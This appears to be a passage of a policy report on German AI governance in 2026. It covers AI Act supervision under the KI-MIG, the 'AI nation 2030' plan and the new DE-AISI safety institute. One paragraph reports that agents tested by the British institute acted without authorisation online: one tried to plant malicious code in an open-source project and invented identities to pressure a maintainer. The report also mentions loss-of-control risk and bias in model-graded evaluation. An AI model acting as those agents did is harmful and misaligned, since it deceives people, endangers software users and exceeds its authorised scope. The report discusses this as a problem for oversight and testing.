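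Banks are most likely to have trouble with these boundaries. BaFin is responsible only for AI "directly" connected with a regulated financial activity. The Bundesrat asked that BaFin supervise all AI in the banks it oversees, so that each bank would have one AI supervisor. The government refused because BaFin would have needed expertise in areas unrelated to financial markets, such as recruitment. The government expected authorities to settle borderline cases quickly. Risk-management software could be an early test, since it affects lending without deciding individual loans.

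The Bundesnetzagentur runs a central complaints office, which forwards each complaint to the right authority and must tell the person who complained where it went. The agency is also the contact point for the Commission and other EU countries.

The agency's coordination and competence centre, KoKIVO, lends expertise to the other authorities on request, offers training and works towards consistent answers to legal questions. It can set up a committee with the Länder but cannot give orders to their authorities. The government says such orders would breach the constitution's ban on mixed federal and Land administration.

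The Bundesnetzagentur must also run at least one AI test environment, where companies develop and try out a system under official guidance before they sell it. Start-ups, smaller firms, universities and research institutes get priority. The Bundesrat objected that the plan did not include the technical infrastructure for training and testing models, which would make the test environment less useful to small companies. The government replied that it had budgeted for the agency's needs and that Länder wanting their own test environments would have to pay for them. A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside the test environment. It must first submit a plan, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

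The AI Act sets fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other breaches. For larger companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for breaches that the Act leaves to national law, such as a company's refusal to explain the role of a high-risk system in its decision to reject an applicant. Authorities cannot fine public bodies such as police forces, but they can order them to stop breaking the rules.

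### The chamber for policing, migration and justice

The AI Act requires special independence for the authorities that supervise AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and elections. A member state can give this role to its data protection authorities or to another body that meets the same standard under the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. In May 2024 Germany's data protection authorities jointly asked for the role. They already supervised police databases, and their independence was not in doubt.

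The government instead chose a three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents. By law the chamber acts "completely independently" and takes no instructions. In its bill, the government argued against using the data protection authorities because two sets of supervisors could interpret the Act differently and would compete for scarce AI specialists. It also said that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, which is what the Act mainly is.

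The Bundesrat suspected that the chamber breaks EU law and warned that the Commission could take Germany to court over it. The government replied briefly, in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the directive's conditions. The bill includes a fuller defence, which is that the Federal President appoints all three members, a statute regulates their terms of office and conflicts of interest, and agency staff answer only to the chamber while they work for it.

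The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "complete independence" strictly. In 2012 it ruled against Austria because the official who managed the country's data protection commission had a superior in the federal administration, and because the commission's office belonged to the Federal Chancellery. The German chamber is further from the centre of government, but its members also run an agency whose AI work is subject to BMDS supervision. The directive also requires a supervisor to have its own staff and a separate public budget, while the chamber relies on the agency for both. The Bundesrat's doubts therefore deserve a better answer than the government gave, although only a court can settle the matter.

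The government's worry about inconsistency is reasonable, but the police will still have more than one supervisor even with the chamber. Data protection authorities continue to check how the police handle personal data, including the photographs that a face recognition system searches, so they and the chamber will often look at the same system.

### Products, Länder and taxes

The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well, which would have spared the Länder the cost of building up AI expertise in their inspectorates. The government replied that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine, toy or medical device it controls, and that companies had asked to keep the authorities they know. The government's argument is convincing for products, because an inspector who understands infusion pumps can get help with the software from the coordination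 centre more easily than a telecoms regulator can learn medicine.

The split is harder to justify for public bodies. Several Länder may buy the same police software, and up to 16 authorities could then reach different conclusions about it. The problem is even more pronounced for tax offices, because one Land develops each program and all the others use it. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority supervising the developer decide for all the Länder. It also wanted Länder to have the option of transferring their supervision to the federal agency by treaty.

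The government promised to examine both ideas, but neither is in the law. It saw serious constitutional objections to a federal authority supervising Land bodies, though it conceded to the Bundestag that conflicting assessments could cause legal uncertainty and that delays could hamper the police. In the bill, the government had rejected a single national authority created by treaty, mainly for lack of time. That reason has become weaker because the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, which left 16 months from the law's start to negotiate at least a limited treaty on police and tax software.

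A different exception applies to federal tax and customs authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate their AI systems, but it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it takes enforcement action. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry. The government justified this by citing the constitution, which gives the federal tax administration its own chain of command. It added that the handover stops an unlawful situation from continuing while the two authorities disagree, and that the ministry must decide impartially.

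The arrangement prevents deadlock, but it lets the ministry control any case it chooses by withholding agreement until the deadline passes. The ministry also oversees the authorities whose conduct is in question. Sending unresolved cases to the independent chamber would also have prevented deadlock, although the government would probably have seen the same constitutional problem in it. The Bundestag extended the exception to a public-sector pension fund.

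### Posts, costs and the first months

In its bill, the government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts, and the cybersecurity agency BSI another 13. It put the yearly cost at 15.9 million euros for the federal government and 33.1 million for the Länder and municipalities. Parliament's changes raised the estimates slightly, to 35.2 specialist posts and 16.3 million euros in federal costs (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*). These figures are estimates of need, and the annual budgets determine how much is funded.

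About 45 posts is a small staff for an agency that has to supervise most private-sector AI, support the chamber, advise other authorities, answer companies' questions and run a test environment. The independent council that checks the cost of federal laws accepted the calculation but called it particularly uncertain.

The Länder disputed the estimate of their own costs more sharply. The government put their one-off cost at 28,000 euros, or 1,750 euros per Land, for setting up supervision that was partly new. The Bundesrat said that this did not reflect reality and that the Länder had had too little time to produce reliable estimates. The government answered that it had surveyed Länder accounting for 76.5 percent of all Land market surveillance and saw no concrete evidence of error. It also refused to cover the cost, because under the constitution whoever carries out a task pays for it. The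 survey may well be sound for product inspectors, who already exist, but it is a poor guide to the cost of supervising a Land's own police and offices, a task added to the bill only in early 2026.

As of November 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur appears not to have announced any fine or ban under the AI Act. It has been a supervisor for only four months, and the high-risk duties, which will produce most of its cases, do not apply until December 2027. The chamber's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. The government must complete a first evaluation of the whole supervisory structure by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the high-risk duties begin. By then it should be possible to assess whether the authorities cooperate, but too early to assess whether they enforce the rules well. A second evaluation is due by July 2029.

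### Enforcement through data protection law

German authorities had been acting against AI companies for years under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2023 several of them questioned OpenAI about ChatGPT's use of personal data. In May 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner moved to stop Meta from training AI on German users' public posts, then dropped the attempt after a Cologne court refused a consumer organisation's request for an injunction.

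Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, went furthest. Kamp found that the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without showing that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's, and in May 2025 asked the company to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

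Apple and Google had to examine the report but could decide whether to remove the app. Kamp took this indirect route because a fine would have been hard to collect from DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU. The KI-MIG would not have moved the case to the Bundesnetzagentur, because data protection authorities remain responsible for transfers of personal data to China.

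## The Merz government's AI plan and safety institute, 2025 to 2026

Before May 2025, several ministries shared responsibility for digital policy. The transport ministry dealt with telecoms networks, the interior ministry with government IT and online services, the justice ministry with cutting red tape, and the economics ministry with much of EU digital law. Merz's coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats moved these tasks to the new BMDS. Its minister, Wildberger, previously ran the company that owns the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. BMDS must also approve most major IT spending by other federal ministries. AI policy is still divided, though, because the research ministry (BMFTR) funds AI research and the interior ministry oversees the BSI.

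In their coalition agreement of April 2025, the two parties promised to make Germany an "AI nation". They wanted a programme for 100,000 AI chips, at least one of the EU's planned gigafactories, and an implementation of the AI Act that would burden companies as little as possible. They did not define the term "AI nation". The ministries admitted in November 2026 that they had lacked a shared understanding of it, according to the Grams IT blog post *KI-Nation 2030* (2026).

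### The plan for 2030

The definition came from an AI task force that the National Security Council, a cabinet committee chaired by the chancellor, set up in summer 2026. Markus Richter, a state secretary at BMDS, led the task force, and its six working groups had only government officials as members. The government presented the result, "Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030" ("Germany as an AI nation 2030"), at its Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November. The plan has 39 pages and 18 key measures in six areas: society, safety, applications, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent.

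The ministries argue in it that the next 12 to 18 months will decide whether Germany can keep up. Despite its strong research, the country risks falling ever further behind the United States and China, and whoever fails to build up technology and talent in time will depend on other people's decisions, as the news agency dpa reported in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026). The main targets are these:

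| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Companies | At least 80 percent of large firms and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones use AI |
| Economy | At least 10 percent of output is AI-based; the number of AI start-ups triples |
| Federal authorities | At least 90 percent use one or more AI applications for core tasks |
| Population | At least 80 percent use AI in everyday life |
| Data centres | Four times the AI capacity of 2025; no more than 2.5 years from application to operation |
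| Frontier AI | Germany has a part in at least three European frontier labs |

Several of these look easy to reach. The Federal Statistical Office found that 48 percent of large companies already used AI in 2024, and an authority meets its target with a single application. The data centre targets are more useful, because anyone can check how long a permit took. The target of 10 percent of output is the hardest to interpret, because a carmaker that uses AI to inspect welds could count all its cars as AI-based, or only the money it saved on inspections. Grams IT counted 46 indicators, some without a target value.

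The plan provides no funding. On page 10, the ministries state that its targets and measures are not funding decisions and do not prejudge any budget. The plan also does not bind the Länder or municipalities, although the government concedes that it needs their help to meet the targets. The 2018 strategy, by contrast, announced a large sum that budgets never fully covered. Leaving out such a sum is arguably more honest, since only parliament can approve spending.

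However, it fits badly with the government's own deadline of May 2028, eighteen months after the summit. On the usual timetable, the Bundestag was about to finish the 2027 budget when the plan appeared, so most new money would have to wait for the 2028 budget and would arrive shortly before the deadline.

Private money will not fill the gap soon. The ministries cite private AI investment in 2025 of about 286 billion dollars in the United States and 3.9 billion in Germany, a ratio of 73 to one. The ratio was about 21 to one in 2022, according to Stanford figures that members of parliament had quoted to the Scholz government. German investment grew by more than two thirds in those three years, but US investment grew much faster.

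#### How much of it is new

In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie accused the ministries of relabelling measures the government was pursuing anyway: EU subsidy programmes, shared data spaces, the data centre strategy, the gigafactory bids and easier immigration for skilled workers.

Earlier documents largely support the charge. BMFTR (2026) had already included the target of 10 percent AI-based output in a May leaflet on the government's technology programme, Hightech Agenda Deutschland. The programme's AI roadmap had a higher target for start-ups than the November plan, with four times the 2025 number by 2030 instead of three times. Neither the government nor the press reports explain the difference.

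State secretaries from the ministries are to meet at least quarterly to review progress (Hesse, 2026, *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*). Under Scholz, the research ministry presented an AI plan that the other ministries never joined, so a common list with regular meetings is an improvement. But the target year falls after the current legislative term, so a different government may have to answer for the results.

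### Four tracks to sovereignty

The most original part of the plan concerns frontier models. The ministries want Germany to be independent of American suppliers but do not expect a European equivalent soon, so they are pursuing four approaches at once.

The ministries describe **assured access to the best foreign models** as "sovereign" access. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie sees this as a decision to keep relying on American companies under a better name. Merz defended the reliance at the summit, saying that German companies need foreign models to stay competitive until Germany's own are ready. That is hard to dispute, because a manufacturer forced to use a weaker model loses business now. But it is unclear what would guarantee this access. A contract can fix prices and notice periods, and a German data centre can keep a model running, but neither can override an American export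 ban.

**European models as a fallback.** European companies would develop the fallback models with "value partners", and dpa reported that the government wants to work more closely with France and Canada on alternatives to the big models. Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha fits this approach. A fallback can be weaker than the best American model, as long as it is good enough to keep a ministry or hospital working and the customer can switch to it quickly. Ministries could start testing the switch now by running some tasks on both their current model and the fallback.

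German manufacturers have data that American labs cannot scrape from the internet, such as years of sensor readings from machine tools. Specialised industrial models trained on this data could predict failures or control robots. Grams IT, otherwise scathing, called this a good idea for a country with little money. But manufacturers guard the data closely, and general-purpose models may become good enough to make many specialised ones unnecessary.

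**New AI and chip designs.** The ministries also want to fund research into alternative AI and chip architectures, hoping to "leapfrog" the current leaders. Research groups in Dresden and Heidelberg, for example, have long worked on chips that imitate nerve cells and could use much less energy. Most of these projects will fail, and few could produce anything commercially useful by 2030. The research is a reasonable use of money, but it cannot help within 18 months.

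In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) saw the tracks as a retreat from November 2025, when Merz and the French president Emmanuel Macron campaigned together for more independence from the United States and China. The government's ambitions had apparently shrunk by August 2026, when the agency report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) described third place as its goal.

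Merz told the summit that "only if we are front-runners can we be sovereign", as quoted in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026). By that standard, third place would not be enough. But the official definition of sovereignty rules out only one-sided dependence, so access to foreign models would meet it if Germany also had a working fallback. Because access alone would not meet it, any new money should go to the European track first.

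### "Team Ja" and "Team Nein"

At the summit, Wildberger divided the German debate into a "Team Ja" (Team Yes) and a "Team Nein" (Team No) and invited everyone to join the first. The argument for Team Ja is that Germany cannot secure its prosperity, sovereignty or democratic values unless it masters AI itself, so it must speed up now so that it can deal with everything else later. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reported that Wildberger wanted both speed and trust.

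Germany has serious reasons to move quickly on AI. A country that adopts a general-purpose technology late has less income to spend on the technology's social consequences and less say over the rules. The German public sector also has a long record of slow digital projects, and the delays were not always due to caution.

Critics objected to the division itself. In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, a report for the Catholic news agency KNA, Menhard (2026) complained that Wildberger had dismissed people who asked about risks as worriers. The organisers had left civil society groups out or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, found that the discussion left out questions such as whether people can reach an authority online and whether it protects their privacy when they do. Jutta Horstmann, who speaks for a business association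 of open-source companies, did not object to the focus on AI but found that the discussion largely lacked substance.

Several of these critics' questions concern how to make AI work, so they are not simply opponents of it. Society is one of the plan's six areas, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie says it hardly appears among the measures. The near absence of EU law puzzled the group most. The AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the biggest platforms) and the planned Cloud and AI Development Act could all affect which suppliers German customers use, but the ministries barely explain what they want from this legislation.

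Leisegang added that Germany is pushing in Brussels to loosen data protection so that companies can train models on personal data, and that the largest American and Chinese companies would benefit most. The government has little reason to want looser rules for the industrial track, because machine tool readings mostly do not identify anyone.

In a 1 December interview covered by Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026), Wildberger predicted strong growth but also said AI could make it harder for young people to start a career, which he called a task for a generation. His view is difficult to place in either camp.

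### How Germany got a safety institute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany signed a statement of intent to support AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain, the United States and Japan already had one, and Germany took two more years to set up its own.

In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a German institute with a broad remit. The idea gained wider public attention in 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the German debate over whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system. Banks run a lot of old software and share payment systems, so a single flaw can affect many of them. A government that cannot test such a model has to rely on what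 its developer chooses to disclose.

The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish the German AI safety and security institute, DE-AISI. A core part of the institute was already at work by early August, according to a BMDS spokesperson. The government formally announced the launch on 31 August.

Bitkom had called for an independent institute on the British model to help the government spot risks early, according to *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Euro Security. In July, Bitkom (2026) published another paper, on preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Its main recommendations were simpler rules for building data centres, better conditions for venture capital and easier access to training data. All three would also benefit the association's members,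 but none would help the government assess what a new model can do.

Daniel Privitera, the founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI risks, was lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, which appeared in January 2025. The report, by around 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the science on the risks of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and Germany nominated Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI. Before DE-AISI existed, individual researchers like these were a large part of Germany's contribution to international work on AI safety.

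### What DE-AISI can do

DE-AISI began as a virtual institution whose staff remain at two existing agencies. The BSI covers security, roughly the danger that someone uses a model for an attack, and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety, the danger that a model causes unintended harm. The institute is to assess advanced models, advise the government and pass security findings to companies and civil society. BMDS also wants it to study the opportunities these models offer. The institute is in contact with its British and French counterparts and with the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

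The institute has no regulatory powers, and most of those involved want to keep it that way. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026), interest groups argue that developers will cooperate more openly with an institute clearly separate from regulators. The current arrangement lacks that separation, because half of the institute's core sits in the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's main AI Act authority. The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, because the Bundesnetzagentur does not supervise frontier model developers.

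A lack of powers limits what a safety institute can do. The British institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot make the company delay its release, and it needs the company's goodwill to test the next one. Wählisch therefore wants Germany to decide in advance who must act on a finding and when to tell the public. Existing law already lets the AI Office take up a case under the AI Act and lets the BSI publicly warn against insecure products, as it did in 2022 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A short written agreement could set out, at almost no cost, when DE-AISI must hand a case to either body.

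Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access but had not actively monitored it. It published an account of the incident and set out to change its testing. DE-AISI will need controls on internet access and active monitoring before its first serious tests.

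### Choices still open

#### Which risks

The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but BMDS has announced a second phase in which the institute will grow and cover more topics. Policy proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. DFKI researchers would also have the institute look at data protection, ethical questions and how well people can oversee AI, including systems that employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use. Bitkom wants the institute to cover only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty.

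Starting with cyber risks makes sense because the BSI has the experts, but it would be a mistake to stop there. No market surveillance authority is equipped to assess the threat from a model that explains how to make a pathogen, and the British incident involved agents acting outside their instructions. The DFKI researchers have a point that AI in hiring or policing will affect many more people in the near term, but those uses already have supervisors under the KI-MIG and data protection law, so a small institute would add more by working on risks that nobody else is examining.

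#### Legal form and pay

A federal authority pays staff on the public-sector scale, while AI companies offer good researchers several times as much. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to 145,000 pounds a year. Pralle and colleagues point to a federally owned limited company (GmbH) as an alternative.

Making DE-AISI a company would not by itself solve the pay problem. Under federal budget rules, organisations funded mainly by federal grants normally may not pay their staff more than the federal government pays its own. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is a limited company (GmbH) but still needed a special law in 2023 to gain more freedom. DE-AISI would probably need a similar exemption.

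An authority with its own statute would also have advantages, because Parliament would define its task and it could exchange classified information more easily with other security agencies. The minister who controls a GmbH can change its purpose or director much more quietly. The Trump administration demonstrated this kind of risk in 2025, when it renamed the American institute and shifted its mission towards national security and competitiveness. A GmbH whose purpose and right to publish are written into law would combine the strengths of both forms.

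#### Location

Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute. Munich has technology companies and a large research community, and Berlin has the ministries that will use the findings. Darmstadt has expertise in engineering and cybersecurity, and Saarbrücken has a strong computer science cluster that includes CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security. Both agencies that supply the institute's core have their headquarters in Bonn, which is not a candidate. Berlin has the best case if the institute will mainly brief the government, and the other cities have a better case if it will mainly do research, so the government would do well to decide the mandate before the location.

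As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have settled the institute's location or legal form. The main step since August was the November plan, in which all ministries backed the institute's expansion. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie welcomed this but warned that DE-AISI must not remain a name for a few pooled posts at the BSI.

### Research and testing to build on

German laboratories already produce work that such an institute could use. In 2025 a team led by Shashwat Goel in Tübingen studied the common practice of using one language model to grade another. Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the team developed a similarity measure that corrects for this and used it to compare the models' mistakes. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Different models' mistakes also became more alike as the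 models grew more capable. An institute that relies on one model to check another could therefore miss errors they share, and would need dissimilar models or humans as judges.

The BSI has published test criteria for AI cloud services, and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS has published a catalogue for assessing whether AI applications are trustworthy. MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative led by the engineering academy acatech, has developed a voluntary quality standard for AI systems that are not classified as high-risk.
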